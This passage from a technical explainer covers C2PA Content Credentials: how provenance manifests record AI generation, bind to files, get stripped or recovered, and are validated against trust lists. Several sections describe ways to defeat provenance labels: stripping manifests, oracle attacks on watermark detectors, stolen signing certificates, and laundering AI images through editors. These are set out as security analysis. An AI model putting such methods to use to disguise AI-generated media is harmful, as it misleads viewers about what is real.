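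The oversight level describes how much people were involved. Google's *ai disclosure assertion.proto* (2026), a schema for software that handles the assertion, lists three values: `fully_autonomous`, `prompt_guided` and `human_validated`. An AI service that signs an image as soon as it is ready usually has no information about later human review. Its manifest will still contain `prompt_guided` even if a person then checks every detail, and the review will appear only if a later program records it.

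The format has not fully settled. Google puts the scientific field inside `contentProfile`, but the white paper's example puts it outside. Software written for one layout could miss the value in a file that uses the other. One of the white paper's examples also gives the model type as the plain word "diffusion", although Google's schema describes the field as a choice from a fixed list.

### One picture, three manifests

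The harbour picture's history involves three manifests. A user asks an AI service for "a lighthouse at dusk", which the service generates, signing manifest 1. An editor then opens a photograph of a harbour, taken with an older camera that does not write C2PA records, and places the lighthouse on the breakwater. The editing program signs manifest 2, whose claim appears above. Finally, a publisher's software converts the picture from PNG to JPEG for a website and signs manifest 3.

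| | Manifest 1: lighthouse | Manifest 2: combined picture | Manifest 3: published file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | AI service | Maker of the editing program | Maker of the export software |
| Actions | `created` | `opened`, `placed` | `opened`, `converted` |
| Digital source type | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, on the `placed` action | None |
| Ingredients | Prompt (`inputTo`) | Photograph (`parentOf`), without a manifest; lighthouse (`componentOf`), with a reference to manifest 1 | Combined picture (`parentOf`), with a reference to manifest 2 |
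| Hard binding | Hash of the lighthouse image | Hash of the combined picture | Hash of the exported JPEG |

The published file contains all three manifests. A validator starts with manifest 3, the active manifest, and follows the references back to manifest 2 and then manifest 1. The active manifest has no AI value, because converting a file to another format involves no AI. Software that reads only the active manifest would therefore miss the lighthouse's origin.

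The validator can check the signatures on all three manifests, but it can compare only the last hard binding with a file, because the viewer does not have the files that the hashes in manifests 1 and 2 belong to. A valid signature on manifest 1 shows that the AI service signed a record for some image. The viewer relies on the editing program's record in manifest 2 for the link between that image and the lighthouse in the picture. If manifest 1 contains a thumbnail, the viewer can at least compare it with the picture by eye.

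The photograph is the weakest part of this history because Manifest 2 records only what the editing program declares about its origin. So the picture of the harbour could itself be an AI image that someone saved without its manifest.

### Removing an assertion

Sometimes a manifest contains information that should not be published. Suppose the metadata assertion in manifest 2 gives the exact location of the photographer's home. The publisher cannot edit the assertion, because C2PA forbids changes once a claim includes it, but can remove it completely, which C2PA calls redaction.

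The publisher's software deletes the assertion or overwrites its contents with zeros. It then lists the assertion's address under `redacted_assertions` in a new claim. The address includes the label `c2pa.metadata`, so a viewer can see what type of information is missing but not what it was. If the picture stays the same, the software records the redaction in an update manifest, which changes only the history.

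The signature on manifest 2 remains valid because the software has not changed its claim. That claim still contains the hash of the deleted assertion, so there is a small risk that someone who suspects a certain address could confirm it by hashing the likely assertion and comparing the results. C2PA therefore allows claim generators to add 16 or 32 random bytes to an assertion before hashing it. If the redaction deletes those bytes too, a correct guess about the address is no longer enough to reproduce the hash.

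Nobody may redact the hard binding or the actions assertion, because a viewer needs them to check the file and understand its history. But if someone redacts an ingredient assertion and no other reference to the ingredient's manifest remains, the software must delete that manifest too, including its actions. The publisher could use this to remove the AI service's whole record from the harbour picture. The `placed` action in manifest 2 would still show that the inserted element came from AI, unless the editing program had left the source type out of that action because manifest 1 already contained it. In that case, no explicit AI marking would remain.

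### Identity assertions

None of the three manifests names the user, the editor or the publisher. The companies behind the software sign them. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), wrote an extension that lets people and organisations identify themselves. The group has since become the Coalition for Creator Claims and Attribution.

The 2024 draft of CAWG's *Identity Assertion* describes an assertion that lets a person or organisation prove they control a digital identity and state their role in making a file. Version 1.0 emphasises that they do this independently of the claim generator, and that viewers can check it independently too. The magazine could add one to manifest 3 to identify itself as the publisher. The file would then have the software company's signature for the technical record and the magazine's signature for its role as publisher.

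The magazine's signature has to cover the file's hash as well as the magazine's name, or a forger could copy the identity assertion into another picture's manifest. The signature does not make the magazine responsible for everything else in the manifest. Identity assertions are optional, so people can leave them out if publishing their names could endanger them.

CAWG has also taken over statements about whether others may use a file to train AI. C2PA clarified in January 2026 that its own specification contains no standard assertion on this, after a consultation in the European Union referred to one.

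### C2PA beside PROV

C2PA and PROV describe similar histories, and several of their terms correspond roughly:

| C2PA | Nearest PROV term | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient | Derivation | Connects a thing with an earlier one |
| Action | Activity | Describes something that happened |
| Signer | Agent | Identifies a responsible party |
| Manifest | Bundle | Groups statements from one source |

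C2PA's ingredients match PROV's derivations well for `parentOf` and `componentOf`, where part of an earlier file ends up in the new one. They match less well for `inputTo`, which is closer to PROV's `used`. PROV lets whoever writes a record decide that an image was derived from its prompt, but C2PA classes such inputs as "contextual provenance rather than compositional derivation".

If an AI service makes four images of a lighthouse from one prompt, a PROV record can show a single activity with four results. In C2PA, an action belongs to the manifest of one file, so the service would write four manifests, each with its own `created` action. A reader would have to infer from the matching prompts and times that the images came from the same request.

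The comparison between signer and agent is the most misleading. A PROV agent can be responsible for a picture or for the work that produced it, whereas a C2PA signer is responsible for statements about the picture. The signer more closely resembles the agent to whom PROV attributes a bundle of provenance statements, but a manifest also contains gathered assertions, for which the signer is not responsible. The program that carried out an action appears in the `softwareAgent` field, and the editor appears only in an identity assertion. Core C2PA has no equivalent of PROV's statement that the editor acted on behalf of the magazine.

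C2PA prevents circular histories, which PROV permits until a validator finds them. In a PROV record, for example, the lighthouse picture can be both older and newer than the combined picture. In C2PA, manifest 2 contains a hash of manifest 1. A circular history would also require manifest 1 to contain a hash of manifest 2, which does not exist until manifest 1 is finished. Each manifest can therefore refer only to earlier ones. These references establish the order in which programs completed the manifests, but a signer can still enter a false time or leave out an edit.

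## How the record is attached to a file, lost and recovered

A manifest is useful to a viewer only if it is still attached to the picture or software can find it again. An embedded manifest store sits beside the picture data rather than in the pixels, so it doesn't change how the picture looks, but it is easily lost when somebody makes a new copy.

### Where the manifest sits

C2PA packs the manifest store into JUMBF (JPEG Universal Metadata Box Format), an ISO standard for nesting labelled boxes. The store is the outermost box and contains one box for each manifest. Each manifest box contains boxes for the assertions, the claim and the signature. The labels work like folder names, so `self#jumbf=c2pa.assertions/c2pa.actions.v2` is the address of the actions assertion in the current manifest. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, gives several reasons for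 choosing JUMBF, including that one manifest can refer to part of another and that box boundaries show exactly which bytes to hash.

The container has to go somewhere that ordinary viewing programs ignore. An appendix to version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specifies the place for each format, including these:

| Format | Where the manifest store goes | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Segments of type APP11, before the image data | A segment holds at most 64 kilobytes, so a larger store fills several in a row |
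| PNG | A chunk named `caBX`, preferably before the image data | The name affects what editing programs do with it |
| MP4, MOV, HEIF | A box of type `uuid` near the start | Browsers based on Chromium stop playing a video at an unknown type of top-level box, so C2PA uses an existing type |
| PDF | An embedded file, like an attachment | One picture inside the document can have a manifest store of its own |

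In the PNG chunk name `caBX`, the lowercase "c" marks the chunk as optional for displaying the picture, and the capital "X" marks it as unsafe to copy. Under the PNG rules, a program that edits the picture and doesn't recognise such a chunk must leave it out of the new file. This makes sense because the old manifest would no longer match the edited picture, but it means an editing program can strip the record just by following the PNG standard.

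If a format has no room for a manifest store, or a publisher prefers not to embed it, the store can be a separate "sidecar" file. C2PA allows people to keep the sidecar next to the picture, in the cloud or on a blockchain. If someone then emails only the picture, the record is not sent with it.

### Plain text

A plain text file has no separate place for metadata. C2PA added support for such files in version 2.3, and version 2.4 defines three ways to attach a manifest to text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* provides software for all three. Encypher sells related services and describes itself as the author of C2PA's text specification.

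The most unusual method stores the manifest as invisible characters at the end of the text. Unicode, the standard list of characters for computers, includes 256 variation selectors, which normally choose between forms of the preceding character, such as the plain and colourful versions of a symbol. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a program can write each byte of the manifest as one selector. A 10,000-byte manifest written this way takes up about 40 kilobytes in the UTF-8 encoding, far more than the words of a typical news article.

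According to Encypher, these characters survive copying and pasting. However, copying only a paragraph from the middle leaves them behind, and pasting the whole text into a longer article carries over a manifest whose hash no longer matches the text.

For source code and similar files, a program can instead put the manifest or its web address in a visible block inside a comment. In an HTML page, the manifest or a link to it goes in the page's head.

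### How the hard binding works

A manifest cannot be bound to a picture by storing a hash of the whole file in the manifest. The manifest is part of the file, so writing the hash into it changes the file and therefore the hash.

C2PA solves this with an exclusion range. Let *A* be the bytes before the manifest store, *M* the store itself and *B* the bytes after it. The file is *A* ‖ *M* ‖ *B*, where ‖ means "followed by", and the hard binding is

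*h* = H(*A* ‖ *B*).

The claim generator also needs to record where *M* begins and ends, but it cannot know the exact size of the manifest until it has signed it. In a JPEG, that size also determines the position of the image data that follows. C2PA therefore prescribes several steps:

1. The claim generator writes a `c2pa.hash.data` assertion with zeros in place of the exclusion range, plus some spare bytes called padding.
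2. It creates a temporary claim and an empty signature with room to grow. C2PA recommends reserving 25 kilobytes.
3. It inserts the store into the file, which fixes the position of everything else.
4. It fills in the start and length of the store and the hash of all bytes outside that range. It shrinks the padding so that the assertion stays the same size.
5. It writes the hash of the finished assertion into the claim, signs the claim and puts the signature into the reserved space. If the signature doesn't fit, it starts again with more room.

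In one of C2PA's examples, the exclusion range starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long. A validator hashes the file through byte 9,959, skips the manifest store, resumes at byte 14,173, and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

The signed claim still protects the excluded bytes, because it contains the hashes of the assertions. The exception is padding, some of which can change without causing an error. C2PA makes claim generators responsible for ensuring that such changes cannot affect how programs interpret the file.

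An exclusion range must also cover some of the fields around the manifest. Each PNG chunk consists of a length, a name, the data and a four-byte checksum, which programs compute from the name and data to detect accidental damage. Inserting the manifest adds a chunk, and filling in the signature changes that chunk's checksum. The hash must therefore leave out the checksum, along with the chunk's length and name. The checksums of the other chunks stay the same.

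Version 2.3 seems to contradict itself on JPEG files. One note suggests hashing the headers of the manifest's segments so that nobody can shorten a segment unnoticed, but a later rule excludes those headers from the hash.

Someone might change an excluded part of a file without breaking the hard binding, and security researchers have found ways to abuse this. Version 2.2 allowed claim generators to exclude ordinary metadata sections, such as Exif, from the hash. Version 2.3 advises them to include such metadata where possible and to use only one exclusion range. For JPEG, PNG and GIF, C2PA now prefers a different type of hard binding, which lists and hashes the parts of a file by name instead of relying on byte positions.

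A long video presents another problem, because viewers should not have to download a whole film before their software can check the first scene. C2PA's solution is a Merkle tree. The claim generator splits the video into pieces and hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. For four pieces with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄:

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

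root = H(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

Suppose the signed manifest contains the root and a player has downloaded only the third piece. The player computes *h*₃ from that piece. If the file also supplies *h*₄ and *h*₁₂, the player can compute the root and compare it with the signed one. With *n* pieces, each piece needs about log₂ *n* extra hashes. For 1,024 pieces that is ten hashes, or 320 bytes per piece with SHA-256. The claim generator can instead put all 1,024 hashes in the manifest, which adds about 32 kilobytes to the manifest but means the pieces need no extra hashes.

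### How files lose their manifests

The hard binding detects changes to a file but does not prevent the manifest from being lost. A screenshot, for example, copies only the pixels on the screen into a new file, without the manifest.

Resizing, re-encoding and format conversion also produce a new file. The program decodes the picture into pixels, processes them and saves the result. Some programs copy the old metadata into the new file. Others discard it, often because they weren't designed to handle C2PA. Social media platforms process uploads in similar ways, and upload tests have measured how often the manifest is lost.

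Deleting the record deliberately is just as easy. A metadata tool can remove the APP11 segments from a JPEG without a private key or any change to the pixels.

These cases leave a validator with only three possible findings:

| What happened | What a validator finds in the copy |
|---|---|
| The camera or AI service never wrote a manifest | No manifest |
| Someone took a screenshot | No manifest |
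| A program resized the picture and discarded its metadata | No manifest |
| Someone deleted the manifest to hide the picture's origin | No manifest |
| A program without C2PA support resized the picture but kept its metadata | A manifest whose hash does not match |
| A C2PA-enabled program resized the picture | A valid new manifest, usually with the old one as an ingredient |

The mismatched manifest can do more harm than a missing one, because a harmless change of size then looks like tampering.

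A viewer who finds no manifest cannot tell which of the first four things happened. The strength of a missing manifest as evidence of AI depends on how often AI images and photographs each arrive without one. Suppose 90% of AI images and 95% of photographs do. A missing manifest then multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-generated by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which would lower a viewer's initial estimate of 50% to 48.6%. It would be strong evidence of AI only if almost all photographs arrived with a manifest.

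Young and colleagues expect this scepticism to grow as C2PA spreads, which could discredit genuine footage, such as citizens' recordings of human rights abuses made on devices that do not write manifests.

### Finding a lost manifest

A manifest can survive the loss of its embedded copy if another copy is stored elsewhere. C2PA calls a searchable database of manifests a manifest repository. If a soft binding lets software find the manifest there, the record is a "durable" Content Credential.

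Suppose an AI service wants the manifest for its lighthouse picture to be recoverable if it is separated from the file. The service first embeds an invisible watermark containing an identification number, because adding the watermark later would change the pixels and break the hard binding. It then hashes the watermarked file, signs the manifest and stores a copy in the repository under that number. When someone posts a screenshot of the picture, a viewer's software can decode the watermark and use the number to request the manifest. C2PA published a standard interface for such requests with version 2.2.

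A fingerprint stored with the manifest can serve the same purpose. The viewer's software then searches the repository for the closest match to the screenshot's fingerprint.

In either case, the viewer receives the manifest of an earlier file. The screenshot doesn't match the hash in that manifest, so the software cannot rule out that someone painted a ship into the picture before posting it. Soft and hard bindings serve different purposes, and for this sort of reason C2PA forbids using a soft binding as a hard one. At best, the manifest includes a thumbnail to compare with the screenshot.

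The hash can still match if someone deleted only the manifest. If the repository's owner shuts it down or deletes the entry, the watermark can no longer be used to recover the manifest.

### Microsoft's case for combining manifests and watermarks

Young and colleagues examined how reliable such combinations could be. They assumed that a company creates and signs media in a well-protected cloud service, adds a watermark, stores a fingerprint and links both to the manifest. They then listed what a validator might find after various attacks and errors. The embedded manifest can match, not match or be missing, while the watermark and the fingerprint each have five possible results. They count 60 combinations of these results as possible.

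Only 20 of the 60 give high confidence that the file is the one the company signed and that the company's statements about it are unchanged. They reach this result by two routes:

- The file contains a valid manifest whose hash matches.
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches.

Both routes end with C2PA's cryptographic hash. The validator uses the watermark only to find it, so Microsoft does not consider a watermark alone sufficient. A manifest alone gives equally strong evidence, but anyone can delete it. Using both can restore full confidence after a simple deletion.

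After a platform resizes a picture, the picture's hash no longer matches the one in its recovered manifest. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to forensic investigators. A tool that followed this advice would not display the recovered manifest of a resized picture, even if nobody had tampered with the picture. Young and colleagues therefore also want platforms to preserve manifest details and to explore adding new manifests when they change a file.

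They rank fingerprints lower partly because unrelated pictures can match. A simple fingerprinting program might shrink a picture to an eight-by-eight grid and write 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the others, producing 64 bits. A resized copy will have almost the same bits as the original, but two different photographs of a lighthouse against a bright sky might also have similar bits. More advanced fingerprints produce fewer false matches, but the number still grows with the size of the database. If the chance that two unrelated pictures match is one in 100 million, a search among a billion pictures will return about ten false matches.

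For this reason, Young and colleagues recommend that people review possible matches. The company may then have to store thumbnails for reviewers to look at as well as fingerprints, and a video may need a fingerprint for every frame. This makes the method expensive at scale. One advantage of fingerprints is that nobody can strip them from a file.

Watermarks can be removed too, and the study cites methods that do so almost completely with little loss of quality. A public watermark detector makes an oracle attack possible, in which the attacker keeps changing the picture slightly until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues recommend safeguards such as multiple watermarks before a company opens its detector to the public. They expect that the most capable attackers, such as governments, can defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

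Microsoft helped found C2PA, so its support for signed manifests is unsurprising. Its study lists 60 possible combinations but does not estimate how often each occurs. Until C2PA becomes more common, most files will have no manifest, watermark or fingerprint match, according to the study.

### Reversal attacks

The Microsoft study also describes "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Some of them require no forgery.

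Suppose a genuine photograph shows a police officer hitting a protester. A supporter of the police opens it in an AI editing tool and erases a paper cup from the pavement. The tool accurately records an AI edit and adds its watermark. If a platform reads only the watermark and labels the picture "AI-generated", people may believe the assault was made up. Every technical component has worked correctly, but the short label creates a false impression.

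Young and colleagues propose showing viewers the edited region and a thumbnail of the original. In this example, viewers would see that AI had changed only the area around the cup. This defence needs the full manifest, not just the watermark.

An attacker can make an AI image look real by removing its manifest and watermark, for example by processing a screen capture of it. The attacker then signs the result with a certificate stolen from a device and adds an assertion that a camera took the picture. A validator can reject the new manifest if someone has reported the theft and the validator's trust list is up to date. Otherwise it will report high confidence in a false record.

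These scenarios are hypothetical. The study leaves detailed user research to later work, so it does not show that seeing an edited region and a thumbnail would change a sceptical viewer's mind.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

In Microsoft's procedure, a validator that finds a valid manifest with a matching hash does not need to look for a watermark. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, by researchers at Case Western Reserve University and the University of California, Los Angeles, tests a case in which this shortcut fails because the manifest presents an image as a person's work but the watermark identifies it as AI-generated.

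The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available AI model. They embedded a 256-bit watermark in each with Meta's Pixel Seal and produced several versions:

| Version | Watermark | Manifest | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | None | 500 |
| Watermarked | Yes | None | 500 |
| Honest | Yes | States that an AI model created the image | 500 |
| Misleading | Yes | States that a photo editor edited it, without mentioning AI | 500 |
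| Misleading, after processing | Yes | Same as above | 1,500 |

For the last row, they applied JPEG compression, a 10% crop, or a simulated screenshot that shrank, compressed and enlarged the image to each watermarked image before signing it. That makes 3,500 test images, 2,000 of which contained a contradiction.

Their detector reported a watermark if it read more than 75% of the 256 bits correctly. An image without a watermark should match about 128 bits by chance. If the matches are like coin flips, 192 is eight standard deviations above that average, so false alarms should be extremely rare. In practice, the detector read an average of 50.2% of the bits correctly in the original images and 99.9% in the watermarked ones. The worst result after processing was 90.2%.

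The researchers also uploaded an image to Content Credentials Verify, a public validation website. The site labelled the image AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but with the misleading one it listed the same image as edited by a person and did not mention AI. Both results included a warning about an unrecognised certificate issuer, because the researchers had created their own certificate. They argue that a certificate from a recognised issuer would remove the warning and leave the contradiction unnoticed.

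Their proposed check reads both signals and compares them:

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | Manifest discloses AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | n/a | No information |
| No | Yes | n/a | Evidence of AI, but no history |
| Yes | No | n/a | The manifest is the only evidence |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Both signals agree |
| Yes | Yes | No | Contradiction |

The check classified all 3,500 images correctly, but the researchers had inserted both signals themselves and used a strong watermark that nobody tried to remove. The result shows that a validator can detect such contradictions when the watermark is readable. If an attacker removes the watermark first, the image falls into the third row, where the misleading manifest is the only evidence. The researchers acknowledge that this would be more dangerous than the contradiction, but they did not test any images from that row.

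A contradiction also does not show which signal is false. An attacker could copy an AI watermark into a real photograph, and the check would then treat an accurate manifest as misleading. The check could also raise false alarms about accurately labelled AI edits. It looks for the source type `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, so a manifest that correctly uses `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` for a partly synthetic picture would apparently fail. The published harbour picture could fail as well if the validator read only its active manifest.

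The paper says C2PA lets signers omit AI origins. C2PA contradicts this in its July 2026 white paper, which requires the manifest of a newly generated AI image to include an AI source type. The misleading manifest printed in the paper also lacks the required `created` or `opened` action. But an attacker could fix that by stripping the AI service's manifest, opening the image in an ordinary editing program and saving it again. The program would then truthfully record that it had opened a file of unknown origin and that a person had edited it. C2PA's rule applies to the AI service, and the editing program cannot detect that the image is AI-generated unless it checks for a watermark.

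The researchers suggest that C2PA could require signing programs to do this. But each watermark needs its own decoder, and some companies keep theirs private or license them only to selected partners, so an editing program could check only for the watermarks it had permission to read. Making every decoder public would give attackers the tools for oracle attacks.

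## Who signs and how a signature is checked

The misleading manifests in the Pixel Seal experiment had correct signatures. The validation website displayed a warning only because the researchers had issued the certificate to themselves. A validator has to check both that a record hasn't changed since it was signed and that the signer is one it accepts.

C2PA bases trust decisions on the signer's identity, and the signer is normally a product such as a camera, an app or an online service. For the published harbour picture, the newest signature shows that a certain company's export software signed these statements about this JPEG, but not that the statements are true. The specification's trust model diagram places the viewer outside the model because C2PA covers only how software identifies the signer.

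### The checks in order

Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification sets no fixed order for the phases of validation, but some depend on others. A validator could check the harbour picture in the sequence below. The codes are the standard ones for reporting a failure.

| Check | Code on failure | What it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Find the active manifest | None, or `manifest.inaccessible` | The file has no record, or a record stored online is unavailable |
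| Read the claim | `claim.missing`, `claim.multiple`, `claim.malformed` | The record is damaged or badly made |
| Verify the signature | `claimSignature.mismatch` | Someone changed the claim after signing |
| Follow the certificate chain | `signingCredential.untrusted` | The chain does not lead to an authority on the validator's list |
| Compare the dates | `claimSignature.outsideValidity` | The certificate was not valid at the relevant time |
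| Look for a revocation | `signingCredential.ocsp.revoked` | The authority withdrew the certificate |
| Hash the assertions | `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch`, `assertion.missing` | Someone changed or deleted a statement |
| Hash the file | `assertion.dataHash.mismatch` | The file changed, or the record belongs to another file |
| Check the ingredients | `ingredient.manifest.mismatch`, `ingredient.manifest.missing` | An earlier manifest is not the one the signer referred to, or is gone |

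The validator first looks in the place the file format reserves for manifests and takes the last manifest in the store. If nothing is embedded, it can follow a link in the server's reply or in the file's XMP data, or look for a file with the same name and the extension `.c2pa`. If a JPEG contains two manifest stores, the validator treats it as having none.

The signature comes with the signer's certificate and any intermediate certificates, but normally not the root certificate at the top of the chain, which the validator must already have on its trust list. The validator also checks what each certificate may be used for. Only an authority's certificate may be used to issue other certificates, so someone who steals a camera's key cannot use it to create further accepted signers.

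Next, the validator hashes each assertion and compares the result with the hash in the claim. Validation fails if the hashes differ, if the manifest contains an assertion that the claim does not list, or if the manifest does not have exactly one hard binding. An assertion may be missing only if a later manifest lists it as redacted.

The validator then checks the file hash, but only for the active manifest. If the hard binding excludes anything besides the manifest store, the validator reports this as information, not as a failure. A mismatch is harder to interpret when the manifest came from outside the file, because the validator cannot determine whether the picture was altered or the manifest belongs to a different picture.

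Viewers don't have the files behind the older manifests, so C2PA requires some of the checks to be done when files are combined. When the editing program placed the lighthouse in the harbour picture, it had to fully validate the lighthouse file and store the results in the ingredient assertion. Those results can include the specification version and the address of the trust list the program used. A later validator can then report what has since changed, for example that it no longer accepts the AI service's certificate.

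Software that displays manifests should not show the contents of one that fails validation. If it does, C2PA requires it to warn viewers not to attribute the information to the signer.

### What a time-stamp proves

Certificates expire, usually long before people stop using the pictures signed with them. For example, the export software might sign the harbour picture on 3 November with a certificate that is valid until 31 December 2026. Without further evidence, a validator has to compare the certificate with the current date, so the picture would start to fail validation on 1 January 2027 even though nobody had changed it.

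A time-stamp authority prevents this. It is a service that confirms when it received a piece of data, using a format defined in the internet standard RFC 3161. The export software computes a hash of its own signature *s* and sends it to the authority, which adds the current time *t* and signs both:

time-stamp = Sign(authority's private key, H(*s*), *t*)

The software stores the result with the manifest. A validator hashes *s* again, compares the two hashes, verifies the authority's signature and traces its certificate to a second trust list that C2PA keeps for such authorities. If these checks pass, the validator judges the software's certificate as of *t* instead of today's date, so the picture can remain valid for decades.

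The authority receives only a hash, so it does not see the picture and cannot vouch for anything in it. What the time-stamp proves is that the signature existed at time *t*, and C2PA's guidance for developers accordingly calls a time-stamp "proof of existence". The signature covers the file's hash, so the file existed by then too:

file completed ≤ signature made ≤ *t*

A time-stamp doesn't show how old the content was when it was signed. Somebody could open a photograph from 2016, sign it today and get a valid time-stamp with today's date. A time-stamp from time *t* can help expose a picture that supposedly shows an event after *t*, but not an old picture that someone passes off as new.

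Cameras can sign without an internet connection, and another program can add the time-stamp later. If a photographer records a flood on Monday and reaches a network on Thursday, the time-stamp will show Thursday. The manifest may also contain the camera's own time, but this is only the signer's statement. The specification calls it the "claimed time of signing" and does not let validators use it to judge an expired certificate.

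The validator ignores a defective time-stamp and checks the certificate against today's date instead, so the defect alone does not invalidate the manifest. But if a sound time-stamp falls outside the certificate's validity period, the validator rejects the manifest, even if the certificate is valid today.

### Revocation

An authority can also withdraw a certificate before it expires, for instance because someone has stolen the key. Validators learn of this through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which software sends the authority a query about one certificate and receives a signed response. C2PA recommends that the signing program send this query just before it signs and store the response in the manifest, which is called stapling. With the stored response and a time-stamp from the period it covers, a validator can confirm that the certificate had not been withdrawn at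 that time, without contacting anyone.

Without a stapled response, the validator may query the certificate authority, but it doesn't have to. The query could reveal to an observer which file somebody is examining. A validator that skips the query reports `signingCredential.ocsp.skipped`, and one that gets no reply reports `signingCredential.ocsp.inaccessible`. Neither counts as a failure. If the authority offers no way to query it, the validator treats the certificate as not revoked. A validator can therefore accept a manifest signed with a stolen key even after the authority has revoked the certificate.

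Pictures signed before a signing key is stolen should stay valid. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* says time-stamps make this possible by letting a validator confirm a signature even if the authority has since revoked the certificate. Version 2.3 has narrower rules for online checks. A validator can accept an earlier signature only if its time-stamp lies within the period that the authority's answer covers, and an answer fetched a year later normally won't cover the time of signing. Programs that use stapling avoid this problem. Golaszewski and colleagues, who found other flaws in the specification, advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

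### Well-formed, valid and trusted

C2PA defines three states for a checked manifest. A manifest is well-formed if its structure and contents follow the rules. It is valid if it is also correctly signed, its dates are consistent and the validator has found no revocation. It is trusted if it is valid and its certificate traces back to an authority on the list. "Trusted" here means only that the validator recognises whoever vouched for the signer.

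The specification is slightly inconsistent about certificates from unknown authorities. Its definition of a valid manifest does not require a listed authority, but its validation procedure requires validators to reject a claim whose certificate does not trace back to one. In practice, software distinguishes valid manifests from trusted ones. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2*, the documentation of an open-source C2PA library, lists three possible outcomes, `Invalid`, `Valid` and `Trusted`, and describes a valid manifest store as one that is well-formed and passes the cryptographic checks. By that definition, anyone can produce a valid manifest store with a certificate they made themselves. `Invalid` can also appear when a developer has switched validation off.

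Websites tend to describe these states in everyday language. C2PA signed some of its public test files with a test certificate, and its Verify site labels each one "issued by an unknown source". The phrase refers only to the certificate, not to whether the picture has changed.

### The trust lists

C2PA's interim trust list determined which signers the Verify site recognised. It contained individual certificates as well as those of certificate authorities. The official trust list, which C2PA launched in 2025, contains only authorities. They must follow a public certificate policy and may issue certificates only to products that have passed the conformance programme. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026 and no longer accepts new certificates on it.

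Products can keep signing with certificates on the frozen list until those certificates expire, and C2PA says it will always consider content signed before then valid under its older trust model. Once a certificate has expired, a validator following the specification can confirm that content was signed in time only if the manifest has a time-stamp the validator accepts.

Validators may ignore the interim list or use it alongside the official one, but if they use both, they must show which list a signer is on. The Content Authenticity Initiative says that Verify still uses the interim list and that a move to the official lists is planned, but gives no date. Until then, C2PA's own website could show a new conforming product as an unknown source.

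The official list is a minimum, and the specification encourages validators to let users add other authorities. A user can also keep a private "address book" of individual certificates, such as one that a colleague handed over in person. IPTC maintains a separate list of news publishers for C2PA validators, which includes Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Validators can use it to identify which newsroom vouches for a file, which the C2PA list does not establish.

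Commercial authorities have begun to sell the certificates. In a February 2026 press release, *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates*, SSL.com described itself as the first publicly trusted authority to issue them for real products. Google (2025) is also a certification authority, and it makes phones and apps that need certificates. It argues that authorities have an incentive to issue certificates only to genuine copies of apps from trusted developers, because doing otherwise would undermine the system.

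### The conformance programme

The programme opened in June 2025, according to the World Privacy Forum. It covers products that write manifests, products that validate them and the authorities that issue certificates. Anyone can build C2PA software without taking part, but only participants get a certificate under the official list.

Applicants sign a legal agreement with C2PA and submit diagrams and documents about their product. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, this material must cover which other systems the product relies on, how it generates and stores its keys, and how it resists misconfiguration, abuse and attack. The programme's staff then discuss any open questions with the applicant.

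C2PA's *FAQs* call this a "conformance and security evaluation", but it is less like a laboratory test than the phrase suggests. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk Scott Perry gave shortly before the launch, reports that applicants in the first phase would themselves assert that they met the requirements. The organisers chose self-assertion because audits are complex and they wanted to start quickly. A place on the list therefore shows that C2PA has accepted a company's binding statements about its product, but it is weaker evidence that the product would withstand a determined attacker.

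Two assurance levels express how confident a viewer can be that a product signs only what it is designed to sign. Level 2 has the stricter security requirements. Before issuing a certificate, an authority may ask for evidence from the device, such as a statement from a phone's security hardware that the request comes from a genuine copy of the app. The certificate includes the level, so a validator can read it.

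C2PA sets a maximum level for each product, but a particular copy may receive a lower one. So two phones with the same camera app could sign at different levels, perhaps because one has older hardware, and a photo signed at either level could still show a staged scene.

The FAQs also state that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptography, which they call infeasible. But a forger can instead steal a key or trick a genuine product into signing, so the programme has security requirements.

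### Which products sign

C2PA's online directory, the Conformance Explorer, lists the products that have passed. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Marketplace* lists a wider range of C2PA products and puts a tick beside the conforming ones.

Google's Pixel Camera is the best-documented product in the programme. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced that the app had reached Level 2 on the Pixel 10 and would add Content Credentials to every photo. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* confirms that the Pixel 10 was the first device at that level. Lynch and Hanna noted that mobile apps could reach Level 2 only on Android at the time. Signing every photo matters at least as much as the level, because people don't have to switch anything on.

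Camera makers started earlier but have moved more slowly. Leica and Nikon began adding C2PA support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Samsung added it to its Galaxy S25 phones in early 2025. After two weeks of testing, PetaPixel found the system "mostly useless" and blamed the uneven rollout rather than the technology.

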